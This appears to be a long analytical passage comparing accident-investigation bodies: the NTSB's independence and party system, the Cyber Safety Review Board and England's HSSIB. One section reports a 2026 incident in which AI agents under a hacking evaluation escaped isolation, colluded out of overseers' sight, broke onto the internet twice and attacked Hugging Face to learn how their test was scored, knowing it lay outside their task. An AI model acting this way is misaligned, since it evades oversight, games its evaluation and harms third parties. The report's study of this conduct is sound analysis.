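Friedrich did not put the NTSB in that category, and on 31 October 2026 she dismissed both of Brown's suits. She held that, under *Slaughter*, NTSB members wield executive power, so Congress cannot shield them from removal. She also rejected the discrimination claim because his removal was neutral on its face. Brown may file that claim again, but not the one based on the removal statute. He had 60 days to appeal, and the docket showed no appeal by 16 November. His term ends on 31 December 2026, so even a successful appeal would probably come too late to give him much time on the board.

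NTSB members cannot count on protection from dismissal. The statute still restricts their removal, and the Supreme Court has not ruled on the NTSB itself, so another court could rule differently. But the only court to decide the question sided with the president, and two members have already lost their seats.

The remaining rules give the board limited protection. The Senate must confirm any replacement, but it confirmed DeLeeuw while Brown's suit was still in court. No more than three members may come from one party, but a president does not have to fill the other two seats. The NTSB also needs three members present to act as a board. The Congressional Research Service lists quorum rules among the ways Congress can still limit a president's control, because the Senate can refuse to confirm nominees until a commission is unable to act. This is a poor defence for an investigator, because a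 president who wanted to stop the board from adopting a report could also leave it without a quorum by firing three members and nominating nobody.

### The democratic objection

The ruling has a serious democratic argument behind it. Voters choose a president, who is responsible for what the executive branch does. If officials with public authority can ignore the president, voters have no way to hold anyone responsible for those officials' mistakes. The Supreme Court majority argued that when power is concentrated in the president, people know "whom to blame—and whom to fire". It also said that independent agencies do not escape politics, because officials who need not fear the president often defer more to Congress.

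Sotomayor's answer also appealed to democracy, noting that elected legislators had set up the independent agencies and elected presidents had signed the laws. FedManager's *Supreme Court Narrows 90-Year-Old Limits on Presidential Removal Power* quotes her accusing the majority of discarding a "democratic regime" for a theory of total executive control. Slaughter said the ruling lets presidents replace watchdogs with "lapdogs".

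That debate was mainly about regulators, and the objection is much weaker against a body that only advises. The FAA, for example, was free to refuse the recommendation on door plugs, and its Administrator answers to the president, so voters unhappy with the decision would know whom to blame. Controlling the investigator would add little to the president's control over aviation policy, but it would let the president influence the evidence that voters use to judge the president's own agencies. Even under the statute, a president could always remove a member for neglecting the job.

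The NTSB does more than advise, though. It can subpoena companies, its findings can badly damage a manufacturer's reputation, and it decides licence appeals. The appeals are the easiest to give up, because Congress could move them to another tribunal without harming accident investigation. Without them, the NTSB would have a better claim to be the kind of investigative body that *Slaughter* left open. Subpoenas might be less of a problem, because *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), which the majority cited, compared investigative powers to those that Congress could give its own committees, and congressional committees issue subpoenas. That may not be enough for today's court, especially after Friedrich's ruling. A government that wants to protect a new investigator from dismissal would still be wise to give it no power to decide anyone's rights.

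### The Cyber Safety Review Board

The Cyber Safety Review Board had far less legal protection than the NTSB. President Biden ordered its creation in May 2021, after Russian intelligence had used SolarWinds software to break into US government agencies. The Department of Homeland Security set it up the following February. The board relied on the department for its staff and had no power to compel evidence. Its part-time members were senior federal officials and security specialists from companies such as Google and Palo Alto Networks, and one of the department's under secretaries chaired it.

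Its best-known report, published in April 2024, concerned Microsoft. In 2023, hackers linked to China had broken into the email accounts of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. They downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. They got in by forging credentials with a cryptographic key that Microsoft had created in 2016 and should already have retired. The State Department noticed the intrusion and alerted Microsoft.

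The board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate and needed an overhaul. It also got Microsoft to correct its public explanation of how the hackers probably got the key. Microsoft had published the explanation in September 2023 and later told the board that it was inaccurate. The correction came in March 2024, after the board had repeatedly asked whether Microsoft was going to make one.

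The report's public criticism of Microsoft, one of the government's largest suppliers, had visible effects even though the board had no legal force. In May 2024 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told employees to put security ahead of other priorities, including new features, and the company tied part of its senior executives' pay to security. In June its president, Brad Smith, told a House committee that Microsoft accepted responsibility for every issue the board had raised and was acting on all 16 of the recommendations that applied to it. The report was not the only cause of these changes, because Microsoft had announced a security programme in November 2023 and then suffered another serious breach, this time by Russian hackers.

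The board could do this because Microsoft cooperated and the department wanted the review. Including members from industry also created a risk that competitors would judge one another. The board's deputy chair, Heather Adkins, worked for Google, one of Microsoft's main rivals, and another member served as deputy chair for the Microsoft review.

The board was in a weaker position to examine the government's own failures. Biden had ordered it to begin with the SolarWinds attack. It instead reviewed a flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of software, and never produced a report on SolarWinds. The department said this was because others had already studied the attack closely. That may be true, but a proper review would have had to examine why federal defences, some run by the department, had missed the intruders for months. The president and the homeland security secretary decided what the board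 would review, so its members could not insist on investigating this.

On 20 January 2025, the first day of the new administration, the acting homeland security secretary ended the memberships of all the department's advisory committees, including the board, citing a commitment to eliminate the misuse of resources. The dismissals cut short the board's recently begun investigation of Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign against American telephone companies. Unlike Brown, the board's members had no statutory protection to invoke in court. A bill introduced in 2026 would establish a cyber and AI review board by statute.

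### Which protections mattered most

A statute backed by permanent staff and funding made the greatest difference to independence. The White House dismissed Brown, one of the NTSB's five members, but the agency kept working. Seven weeks later, the remaining four members unanimously criticised the FAA over Flight 1282. The NTSB's investigators, who issue nearly all its reports, are career employees and stay when members are dismissed. By contrast, when an acting secretary dismissed the members of the Cyber Safety Review Board, no separate agency remained to finish the work.

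Independence also depends on who chooses the cases. The Microsoft report shows that a body with weak formal independence can be frank about a company, at least when its political superiors allow it. The missing SolarWinds report shows how easily those superiors can avoid similar scrutiny through the choice of cases, without suppressing or editing a report. The NTSB's statute, by contrast, required an investigation of the Potomac collision whether or not the findings would reflect badly on the FAA.

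Neither body could order anyone to change, so both got most of their influence from their freedom to publish. But a body has to continue to exist and open an investigation before it has anything to publish.

The evidence on whether dismissals affect the board's findings is harder to interpret. The day after the Potomac collision, the president suggested that diversity policies at the FAA were partly to blame. A year later, with Brown gone, the board still found serious fault with the FAA's own decisions, so losing one member did not make it visibly timid. But Brown attributes his dismissal to his race rather than to anything the board had found, so his case is weak evidence of what would happen if a president fired members over a particular report. The board also adopted its Potomac findings before Inman's dismissal and before the courts had ruled that members could be fired at will. If members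 now soften a finding to keep their seats, the public may never know, because there will be no stronger version to compare it with.

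## Getting evidence from those under investigation

After an accident, the companies that may be at fault usually hold most of the evidence and employ the people who understand it best, so an outside investigator starts without either. Boeing, for example, had the factory records for Flight 1282's door plug and the engineers who knew how the plug was supposed to stay in place.

The law lets the NTSB take evidence without the owner's consent, and the party system lets it use experts from the company under investigation. The outside researchers who looked into a hacking incident at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 had no legal powers, so they could see only what OpenAI agreed to show them.

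### What the NTSB can demand

An airline's obligations start before any investigator arrives. The Code of Federal Regulations (2022), the government's compilation of agency rules, requires the airline to preserve the wreckage, the recorders and the aircraft's records until the NTSB takes custody of them or releases them. Until then, nobody may move the wreckage except to rescue people, prevent further damage to it or protect the public. The airline must also keep its internal documents and memos about the accident until the NTSB says otherwise.

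The U.S. Code's *Inspections and autopsies* gives NTSB staff their main powers. An investigator who shows credentials and a written notice may enter the accident site and "do anything necessary to conduct an investigation". Investigators may also inspect any related record or facility during reasonable hours. The regulations let them take away wreckage and records they need, and question anyone with relevant knowledge.

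The NTSB alone decides who tests a piece of evidence, which test they use and who watches. Some tests damage the evidence, so a manufacturer allowed to test a broken component first might leave nothing for anyone else to check.

In May 2024 Congress gave the NTSB the power to require a manufacturer, its suppliers or its parent company to hand over design data detailed enough for the agency to run its own physics simulations of an accident. The NTSB can also demand whatever it needs to decode a recorder. Without the design data, investigators might have to rely on a simulation by the company whose product had failed.

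If people will not cooperate, the NTSB can issue a subpoena, a legal order to testify or produce evidence. It can summon witnesses and documents from anywhere in the United States, but it cannot punish a refusal itself. Under the U.S. Code, it must ask a federal district court to enforce the subpoena, and the court can treat continued disobedience as contempt. The NTSB's own fines are small, capped at $1,850 in the 2022 regulations, and apply to only a few provisions, such as the duty to preserve an aircraft after an accident.

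The NTSB has priority over other federal agencies, so it has the first right to examine wreckage and interview witnesses. Even when the FBI takes the lead because of a suspected crime, the NTSB can continue its own investigation under the U.S. Code.

A witness may bring one representative, who can be a lawyer, to an interview. The representative may not add to the testimony or argue for the witness's employer, and the investigator can remove one who tries. Without this rule, a company could send its own lawyer to speak for a mechanic whose testimony might embarrass it. The law also keeps some evidence from being used in court, to encourage people to speak freely.

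Even so, legal powers can only produce evidence that exists. Boeing never created a record of the door plug's removal, so no subpoena could obtain one. Investigators also have to know what to ask for, and when a company has thousands of engineers and decades of files, the people most likely to know which document matters are its own employees.

### How the party system works

The NTSB's *The Party System* describes how the agency supplements its small staff with people from other organisations, known as parties. The FAA has a right to take part in aviation cases, but the NTSB chooses all the other parties and can turn any of them down. A party's employees, activities or products must have been connected to the accident, and it must be able to provide staff whose technical skills the investigation needs.

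The rules exclude lawyers, insurers and anyone who represents people claiming compensation. Where practicable, they also exclude anyone directly involved in the accident. The NTSB almost never accepts outside consultants, because it wants people who know the company's products and operations. These exclusions keep lawsuits out of the investigation but treat the two sides of a lawsuit unequally, because a manufacturer can still send its engineers while bereaved families who are suing it cannot send anyone.

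Each company representative signs the NTSB's *Certification of Party Representative* and thereby accepts four main conditions:

- to follow the directions of NTSB staff
- to withhold nothing relevant from the NTSB
- to take part in order to help the safety investigation, and not to prepare for litigation
- not to claim in a later lawsuit that information received through the investigation is privileged, which would let the company keep it from the other side

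FAA staff do not have to sign, but the same restrictions apply to them. The third condition is hard to enforce because an engineer who helps with an investigation inevitably learns things useful to the employer in court. The form acknowledges that facts from the investigation may end up in litigation.

A major investigation then proceeds roughly as follows:

1. The NTSB's investigator-in-charge assigns the parties' experts to groups, each under an NTSB chairman.
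2. Each group writes up the facts in shared field notes. Every member signs them, and a member who still disagrees about something writes the objection into the notes.
3. The group's chairman turns the notes into a factual report. The parties can comment on a draft but cannot block it.
4. The parties may propose findings, a probable cause and recommendations, which go into the public file.
5. NTSB staff analyse the evidence without the parties.
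6. The board members discuss and adopt the final report in public, and the parties may not speak to them during the meeting.

In return, companies' experts see facts early, so the company can fix a dangerous fault long before the final report. The experts may share information with colleagues who need it for safety reasons, but they must tell the NTSB about any resulting change before making it. A company that reviews its own procedures because of the accident must also give the NTSB the findings.

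Trade secrets get some protection. The company marks the pages it considers confidential, and the NTSB must give it at least ten days' notice before publishing any of them. The company can object but cannot block publication. The NTSB may publish the material if it needs it to support a key finding, a recommendation or the probable cause.

The system tries to let companies help gather facts while keeping them out of the analysis. In practice the two tasks overlap, because deciding which facts to gather can settle much of the analysis. A company's engineer can answer every question truthfully and still fail to mention an old study that would have changed the direction of the inquiry.

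### RAND's warning

Something similar happened after TWA Flight 800, a Boeing 747, exploded off New York in 1996. Boeing joined the investigation as a party. Investigators suspected that fuel vapour in the centre tank had ignited, and Boeing told them it had no studies proving or disproving this. It later emerged that Boeing had studied flammable vapour in the centre tanks of military 747s and had not given the study to the NTSB.

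By the end of the decade, the party system itself was drawing criticism. Salon (1999) objected that the companies that might owe the most compensation for a crash were helping to determine its cause. The NTSB's chairman, Jim Hall, commissioned a study from RAND, a non-profit research organisation. According to Aviation Week's *The Safety Board Study*, the board paid $400,000 for it in 1999.

For *Safety in the Skies* (2000), RAND's Institute for Civil Justice used quantitative and qualitative methods to examine how the NTSB ran its investigations. RAND described the report as the most comprehensive examination of the agency in its 30-year history. It found that the party system worked well in most circumstances, but warned that the system's inherent conflicts of interest could jeopardise the integrity of an investigation, or appear to. It recommended strengthening the system and did not call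 for its abolition. The main conclusions also appear in a companion volume, *Safety in the Skies* (Lebow, Sarsfield and colleagues, 2000).

The study also raised concerns about the NTSB itself, which lacked training, equipment and facilities and had poor control of information. These weaknesses make the conflicts of interest more dangerous, because an agency without good laboratories and enough specialists can check less of what a manufacturer tells it. The study also suggested letting people outside the investigation, such as claimants, ask the NTSB to reconsider a finding when a lawsuit uncovered new evidence. The NTSB could then have used what lawyers found in company files without letting the lawyers into the investigation.

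The NTSB kept the party system, and the main worry about it persisted. The Congressional Research Service (2006) told Congress that people were concerned about the NTSB's heavy reliance on experts from companies with a stake in the outcome, and about industry lobbying NTSB officials over the wording of findings. Some experts wanted the agency to use government laboratories and universities instead. Those institutions could provide metallurgists and software specialists, but probably not someone who knew how a particular factory recorded the removal of a door plug.

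The NTSB tightened its rules when it rewrote them in 2017. The new rules list withholding information as a reason to suspend or remove a party. They also exclude, where practicable, representatives who had a direct role in the accident, and limit what a witness's lawyer may do in an interview. None of this was in the corresponding parts of the 2010 rules attached to the NTSB's party form. The changes came too long after the RAND study to be confidently attributed to it, and they regulate how companies behave without making the NTSB less dependent on them. The 2024 law on design data does more to reduce that dependence.

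It is hard to say how often parties mislead investigators, because a company that successfully kept quiet about a study would not appear among the known cases. The published findings are some reassurance, since the NTSB regularly blames companies that helped it investigate, as it blamed Boeing for Flight 1282. But even if parties cannot stop the NTSB from criticising them, they may still influence which faults it finds.

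### How the NTSB sanctioned Boeing

Boeing broke the rules of that investigation a year before the findings came out. On 25 June 2024, at a press briefing about quality improvements, a Boeing executive gave reporters information from the investigation that the NTSB had not released and offered an analysis of what might have caused the accident. Boeing had signed an agreement that prohibited both.

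The NTSB asked Boeing for an explanation and received a transcript of the briefing. Two days later, it announced its response in *Boeing Sanctioned for Sharing Non-Public Investigative Information With Media* (2024). Boeing remained a party to the investigation but lost access to the information the NTSB was producing. The NTSB said it would subpoena the company to appear at the August hearing, where Boeing, unlike the other parties, would not be allowed to question other participants. It also said it would send details of the breach to the Justice Department, which was already investigating Boeing over an agreement that had followed the two 737 MAX crashes.

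The press briefing mattered to the NTSB because, by the NTSB's account, Boeing had portrayed the investigation as a search for the individual responsible for the door plug, when the NTSB was trying to explain why the accident had happened. A company that gives its version first can direct attention towards a careless worker and away from its own training and procedures, which the NTSB eventually blamed. Boeing apologised the same day. According to Axios' *Boeing sanctioned by NTSB for "blatantly" violating investigative rules* (2024), a spokesperson said the company regretted that its comments had "overstepped the NTSB's role as the source of investigative information".

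The sanction was mild in some ways. The NTSB could not fine Boeing, and it could have removed it as a party but did not. Travel Industry Today's *WHAT WERE THEY THINKING* suggested that the NTSB may have wanted to keep the expertise of Boeing's employees. If so, the case illustrates an awkward feature of the party system: the NTSB will be most reluctant to expel the company it depends on most.

But the NTSB could still cut off Boeing's access to the investigation's evidence without losing access to the company's own records and staff, because it could have subpoenaed what it needed if Boeing had stopped cooperating in response. An investigator without subpoena power would have had to weigh every sanction against the risk that the company would stop answering questions.

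### OpenAI and Hugging Face: investigation by consent

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking skills and meant to keep them isolated, but they found a way to communicate with one another. Most seem to have attacked Hugging Face to learn how the test was scored.

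OpenAI's own conduct was an obvious subject for an investigation. Its staff failed for weeks to notice that models were colluding on an internal message board in May and June, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Staff eventually spotted one escape onto the internet and cleaned up the affected system, but the agents escaped again two days later. OpenAI shut them down only after they hacked Hugging Face.

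At the end of July, OpenAI let in three outside researchers: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) sets out the terms. The plan was for two days at OpenAI's offices, but the company invited them back twice, for six days in all. They took no fee but accepted free credits for OpenAI's models, and estimate that they used about $400,000 worth.

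OpenAI chose the period the researchers could examine, 26 June to 13 July. The two sides agreed on seven questions, mainly about what the agents had done and why. Six closely resembled questions METR had already published as suitable for such an investigation. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which was whether the design of the test had contributed to the misbehaviour.

The agreement ruled out more than it allowed. The researchers were not to assess:

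- the earlier incidents during training, or the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own systems
- how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked
- how far the security breach had extended
- OpenAI's own investigation and its plans to fix the problems
- how the behaviour had arisen in training, or whether it belonged to a broader pattern

An investigation of Flight 1282 on similar terms might have explained how the door plug came off, but it would have had to leave out Boeing's training and the FAA's inspections. The agents' behaviour was still worth explaining, and the researchers had good access to evidence about it. But the two-headed model exists largely to examine how the responsible organisations performed, which these terms excluded.

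Within those limits, OpenAI gave a lot of help. It first supplied about 285 transcripts of what individual agents had done and reasoned, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. When the researchers pointed out gaps, it supplied more, bringing the total to about 1,300. The researchers then took a random sample of 100 messages from the agents' message board and looked for the agents that had sent them. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the board. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

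But the researchers could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They also could not run tests on the main model behind the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated it and said its own researchers could not use it either. There was more material than the three of them could read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model. Copies of that model had taken part in the attack, and the researchers said they could not rule out that it had misled them. The NTSB also borrows experts from the companies it investigates, but it keeps them out of the analysis.

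OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, except a general description of the scope and terms. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty, citing intellectual property, so the researchers had to paraphrase some of the others. For the same reason it removed some context about how the main model had been trained and used. It also commented on the report's structure, emphasis and tone, and the researchers made changes in response.

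The researchers state at the front of the report that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions. This is a useful safeguard, because they could have refused to say so if it were untrue. Readers still have to trust the researchers' judgement about what was important.

### Did the desire for future access affect the report?

Wijk and colleagues disclose in a footnote that METR depends on good working relationships with AI companies. They knew that a report that went badly for OpenAI might discourage companies from inviting outsiders to investigate the next serious incident. They write that this concern "impacted judgment calls we made while navigating the drafting, editing and redaction process", but they stand by their substantive conclusions.

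Critics object to calling such an investigation independent because METR's future access and free credits depend on OpenAI's goodwill, and OpenAI can punish an unwelcome report by not inviting the researchers back. They also argue that the company gets favourable publicity for submitting to outside scrutiny without facing an investigator it cannot control. News coverage gives this last point some support. For example, Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) presented the work as the analysis of two independent testing organisations.

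The researchers themselves think the exercise set an "excellent precedent". They argue that bringing in outsiders early, while a company is still working out what happened, is valuable, and that OpenAI was forthcoming with data during a busy period. They also argue for some restraint on practical grounds, because if companies expect their openness to be used against them, the next one may keep an incident to itself, and the public will learn less.

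The report was not a whitewash, since the researchers published findings that embarrassed OpenAI, including that agents often recognised the attack was outside their task and joined in anyway. But they concede in the footnote that dependence on the company affected the text, which was the critics' main claim. Readers cannot tell how much, because they have no version written without that pressure. The precedent does not oblige OpenAI or anyone else to give researchers access next time, and other companies could cite it when asking for the same control over dates and redactions.

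### Legal powers and consent compared

| Point | NTSB accident investigation | METR and Redwood inquiry |
|---|---|---|
| Starting | The law requires it after a civil aviation accident | OpenAI agreed to it |
| Scope | Can include the company's management and the regulator | OpenAI set the dates, and both sides agreed the questions |
| Preserving evidence | The operator has a legal duty from the outset | OpenAI collected and kept the records |
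| Obtaining evidence | Entry, inspection and subpoena | Requests that OpenAI could refuse |
| Testing | The NTSB alone decides how | No access to the main model |
| Company experts | Work under NTSB direction | Answered questions voluntarily |
| Analysis | NTSB staff, without the parties | The researchers, with heavy use of an OpenAI model |
| Confidential material | The company can object but not veto | OpenAI could remove it |
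| If the company breaks the terms | Loss of information or party status; court action over subpoenas | No sanction |

The one clear advantage of relying on consent is speed. The researchers published their report about six weeks after the attack ended, whereas the NTSB took more than seventeen months to finish its report on Flight 1282. This comparison somewhat overstates the advantage, because the NTSB issued a preliminary report within about a month and its final report covered far more. Still, AI companies replace their models so quickly that a narrow report in August may be more useful than a thorough one a year later.

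The duty to preserve evidence may matter even more in AI than in aviation. When OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, the agents had, by the company's own account, already gained administrator access to the system that held it. The researchers thought it unlikely that agents had altered the records in any important way, but could not rule it out. A legal duty to secure the evidence immediately would have helped only once OpenAI had noticed the problem, and the company had been slow to notice earlier ones.

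The NTSB differs most from METR and Redwood in what it can do when a company does not want an investigation. It can take the company to court, and it can investigate without making the company a party. METR and Redwood would have had to go without the evidence. Some current proposals for an AI incident investigator would therefore give it legal powers like the NTSB's, though the investigator would probably still need the companies' engineers to explain what it found.

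## Finding causes without assigning blame

People who fear being sued, fired or prosecuted have good reason to answer only what they are asked. A subpoena can compel a mechanic to appear, but not to volunteer a mistake that nobody else saw. Accident investigators try to overcome this reluctance through blame-free investigation. Their only aim is to prevent another accident, so they do not decide who was at fault or who should pay, and the law limits how far anyone else can use their work for those purposes.

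A pilot who talks to the NTSB does not get immunity and can still lose a licence or face charges. American aviation offers limited immunity through a separate scheme, in which NASA collects confidential safety reports. The FAA waives the penalty for an unintentional breach of its rules if the person reported it to NASA within ten days and it involved neither a crime nor an accident. Some people have proposed a similar safe harbour for AI developers.

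A blame-free investigation can still be public and critical. The NTSB publishes much of the evidence behind its reports, usually including witness interviews, and its report on Flight 1282 severely criticized both Boeing and the FAA.

### What American courts can use

Under section 1154 of title 49 of the U.S. Code, nobody may use any part of an NTSB accident report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages over a matter the report covers. A jury deciding what Boeing owes an injured passenger should therefore never see the NTSB's finding of probable cause. If juries could see it, companies would have even more reason to fight over the wording of each report.

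Under the NTSB's regulations, the bar covers only the board's report, which contains its conclusions. Lawyers may use the factual reports that investigators write during an investigation. They may also question NTSB staff under oath before a trial, but only about facts, and the staff do not appear in court.

Cockpit recordings have stronger protection. The NTSB may not release the audio to the public, though it must publish the parts of the transcript it considers relevant to the accident. A judge can let the parties to a lawsuit have more, but only after reviewing the material privately and deciding that they could not otherwise get a fair trial. Under its own rules, the FAA also does not use these recordings to fine airline pilots or take away their licences.

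| Material | Can lawyers use it in a damages suit? |
|---|---|
| The board's report and probable cause | No |
| Investigators' factual reports | Yes |
| Published parts of a cockpit transcript | Yes, under the ordinary rules of evidence |
| Cockpit sound and unpublished transcript | Only if a judge finds that a fair trial requires it |
| Testimony of NTSB staff | Facts only, outside the courtroom |
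| The company's own records | Yes, under the ordinary rules of evidence |

Section 1154 applies to damages suits, not criminal trials. It also does little to protect ordinary witnesses, whose interviews will probably end up in the NTSB's public file, where lawyers can read them. American law protects the board's conclusions and cockpit audio much better than it protects what a mechanic tells an investigator.

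### The international rule

Under Annex 13, the sole objective of an investigation is to prevent accidents and incidents, not to "apportion blame or liability". Governments must keep the investigation separate from any proceedings meant to do so.

The annex also protects records, including witness statements, cockpit recordings, medical information and investigators' opinions. A government may not release them for uses other than investigation unless a designated authority, often a court, decides that the benefits of release outweigh the likely harm to the current investigation and future ones. Investigators may put protected material in the final report only when it is relevant to their analysis.

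The High Court in London had to strike that balance after the Shoreham air show crash of 2015, when Sussex police wanted material that the Air Accidents Investigation Branch had gathered. The court gave the police film from cockpit cameras, which existed whether or not the pilot talked, but withheld what he had told investigators. In evidence published by UK Parliament, Carl Macrae, a professor who studies safety investigation, described the ruling as a refusal, made because disclosure would make people less willing to speak to the branch. Prosecutors then charged the pilot with manslaughter, and a jury acquitted him in 2019.

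### How good is the evidence that protection works?

The argument for protecting testimony rests on three claims:

- People speak more freely when investigators cannot pass on their words.
- What they say reveals causes that investigators would otherwise miss.
- Police, regulators and employers can still punish wrongdoing on evidence they gather themselves.

If all three are true, protection improves safety at little cost to justice.

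Reasonable evidence supports the first claim, though most of it concerns reports of minor events. In 2001 Denmark made reports by pilots and air traffic controllers confidential and stopped punishing people for what they reported. According to Naviair, the Danish air traffic control company, its controllers went from filing about 15 reports a year to more than 900 in the first year of the new system. But Denmark made reporting compulsory at the same time, so nobody can tell how much of the increase came from the protection.

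Amy Edmondson's 1996 study of medication errors in hospital units offers similar evidence. Units where nurses rated their managers more highly had more recorded errors, and she concluded that their staff were probably more willing to admit mistakes. The study covered only eight units, and it compared nurses' relationships with their managers under the same law. Neither example shows how much a witness will admit after someone has died.

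The second claim is harder to test, because investigators cannot run the same inquiry twice, with and without protected testimony. The Flight 1282 investigation provides evidence both for and against it. Investigators explained the accident without learning who had opened the door plug. But that person could have told them why nobody made a removal record, which would have helped them judge how much the production schedule contributed. Candid testimony is probably most useful when an accident leaves few physical traces.

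Shoreham is one example supporting the third claim, since the police built a case without the pilot's interviews. Nobody seems to have counted the cases that prosecutors abandoned because the decisive evidence was in an investigator's files. The claim is also weaker when the only evidence of wrongdoing is a confidential admission.

### Blame in practice

Critics of the NTSB can fairly say that a finding of probable cause effectively assigns blame. The finding for Flight 1282 cited a "failure" by Boeing, and newspapers reported it that way. The bar on using the board's reports in court doesn't protect the reputation of a company, or of a dead pilot whose error the board names as the cause.

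Some blame is unavoidable, because an investigator cannot explain an accident without describing what people did. Wording can reduce it. Annex 13 lets investigators list "contributing factors" instead of causes, as Australia's transport investigator does. This makes it harder to read a report as a verdict on one person, though readers can still see whose conduct is listed. The NTSB's work assigns no legal blame, but it isn't entirely free of blame.

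Protection covers only what someone tells the investigator, which limits how far wrongdoers can hide behind it. The original maintenance log still exists, and the police can still interview the same person. Most systems also make exceptions for serious crime, but a witness who cannot tell whether a mistake counts as a crime may then decide to keep quiet anyway.

Victims may also lose access to facts they need. This objection is fairly weak in American aviation, because bereaved families can read the factual reports and obtain the airline's records through a lawsuit. It is much stronger in England's health service, where the law does protect what witnesses say.

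### TWA Flight 800: when the FBI investigates too

A criminal inquiry alongside a safety investigation can undo much of this protection and can keep evidence from the safety investigators. Both sets of investigators want the same wreckage and witnesses, but detectives need to keep their evidence secret from suspects, while the NTSB shares its evidence with the companies involved.

The explosion of TWA Flight 800 in July 1996 killed all 230 people on board. Many witnesses reported a streak of light, and the FBI suspected a bomb or a missile. The NTSB was formally responsible for the investigation, but the FBI had far more people at the scene and took control of much of the evidence.

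The two agencies clashed most seriously over witnesses. FBI agents interviewed hundreds of people and summarized what they said, generally without recordings or transcripts. Federal prosecutors objected to separate NTSB interviews, and the NTSB suspended the work of its witness group. It received the FBI's summaries only later, at first without the witnesses' names. By 1998, when it had the names, it judged that new interviews were unlikely to be reliable after so much time and publicity. It had to rely largely on summaries by agents who had been looking for a crime. Some of the FBI's suggested questions presupposed a missile.

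The FBI suspended its criminal investigation in November 1997 after finding no evidence of a crime. It still objected to the NTSB discussing the witness accounts at a public hearing the next month, and the NTSB left them out. In August 2000 the NTSB concluded that fuel vapour in the centre tank had exploded, most likely because of a short circuit outside the tank.

The FBI had reason to be involved. A bomb was a serious possibility in the first weeks, and the FBI's resources helped to recover and examine the wreckage. The harm came from letting the agency that suspected a crime also control the safety investigator's access to witnesses. Later in 2000 Congress adopted the present rule, under which the FBI takes the lead only if the attorney general suspects an intentional crime.

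A pipeline accident in Bellingham, Washington, is better evidence than TWA 800 that fear of punishment silences people, because most of the TWA 800 witnesses were bystanders with nothing to confess. In June 1999 petrol from the ruptured pipeline caught fire and killed three people, and federal authorities opened a criminal investigation. Employees who had been operating the pipeline declined to talk to the NTSB, citing their constitutional right not to incriminate themselves. The NTSB has no power to grant immunity, so it could not use a subpoena to make them answer.

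### England's safe space for health workers

Health care has the same problem on a larger scale. If a tired surgeon makes a mistake, the medical notes may record what happened but not why. In 2017 the British government set up the Healthcare Safety Investigation Branch (HSIB) inside the National Health Service (NHS), modelled on accident investigators in other industries. The Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), a separate public body with its own statute, replaced it in 2023. It has about 50 staff and covers the NHS and private health care in England.

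HSSIB can compel health workers to give evidence but may not disclose it. MDU Journal's *safe spaces and the health services safety investigations body*, from an organisation that defends doctors in legal disputes, explains this arrangement, known as the "safe space".

The *Health and Care Act 2022* (2022) protects any information, document or object that HSSIB holds for its investigations, that relates to a patient safety incident and that has not already lawfully become public. Anyone who knowingly or recklessly discloses this material commits a criminal offence if they know or suspect that the law forbids it. In its final reports, HSSIB may not assess blame or liability, or say whether a professional regulator should act against anyone.

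HSSIB's *Sharing information* lists four main exceptions. HSSIB may disclose material to deal with a serious and continuing safety risk, to carry out an investigation, or to help investigate or prosecute certain offences. The High Court can also order disclosure. HSSIB can put protected material in a final report if it decides that the benefit to patients outweighs the risk of deterring future witnesses. Its interim chief executive, Rosie Benneyworth, told MPs that the question of disclosure comes up fairly often but that HSSIB sets "a very high bar".

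Several groups have wanted access to the material held in the safe space. The government at first intended to let coroners see it, but the doctors' organisation campaigned against this, and the Act as passed contains no special exception for coroners. The ombudsman who handles unresolved complaints about the NHS also sought access, through an amendment described in PHSO's *Health and Care Bill* (2022).

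Patients have the strongest complaint. Hodge Jones & Allen's *The Healthcare Safety Investigation Branch (HSIB)*, written by a lawyer for a patient seeking documents about her own case, says she had an arguable right to them until the Act imposed "a cloak of secrecy". Supporters of the safe space can reply that patients still have their medical records, and that hospitals have a separate legal duty, the duty of candour, to tell families what went wrong. But Jeremy Hunt, who introduced that duty as health secretary, told MPs in May 2026 that hospital lawyers routinely advise saying nothing because a court case may follow. If he is right, families cannot rely on hospitals to tell them what HSSIB has to keep confidential.

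The government has accepted that the safe space needs limits. It once planned to extend the protection to hospitals' own investigations, which would have let a hospital withhold its findings from the family it had harmed. AvMA, a charity for harmed patients, reports in *Victory for common sense, patient safety and openness* that a parliamentary committee called the idea "wholly misconceived" and ministers dropped it in 2018. The distinction is sensible because a hospital that caused an injury has a liability to conceal, whereas HSSIB has none.

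### The plan to move HSSIB into a regulator

The Care Quality Commission (CQC) registers, inspects and rates health and care providers in England, and can prosecute them. In July 2025, Penny Dash's *Review of patient safety across the health and care landscape* for the Department of Health and Social Care recommended transferring HSSIB's functions to the CQC, where HSSIB would become a "discrete branch" of the regulator.

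Dash argued mainly that there were too many organisations and too many recommendations. About 40 organisations, besides the CQC and those that provide or commission care, had a formal role in the quality of care. Inquiries into maternity care alone had made more than 450 recommendations in five years, and most recommendations to the NHS came without any estimate of cost or benefit. Dash also thought HSSIB had drifted from investigating specific incidents towards making broader recommendations. She wanted it to agree the scope of its investigations with the health department through the National Quality Board, a body led by senior health officials.

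The government put the merger in its Health Bill. In the original version of the Department of Health and Social Care's May fact sheet, *Health Bill* (2026), it argued that providers would pay more attention to recommendations from their own regulator and that the CQC would learn from HSSIB's investigators. The first is the best argument for the merger, because safety recommendations save no lives if providers ignore them.

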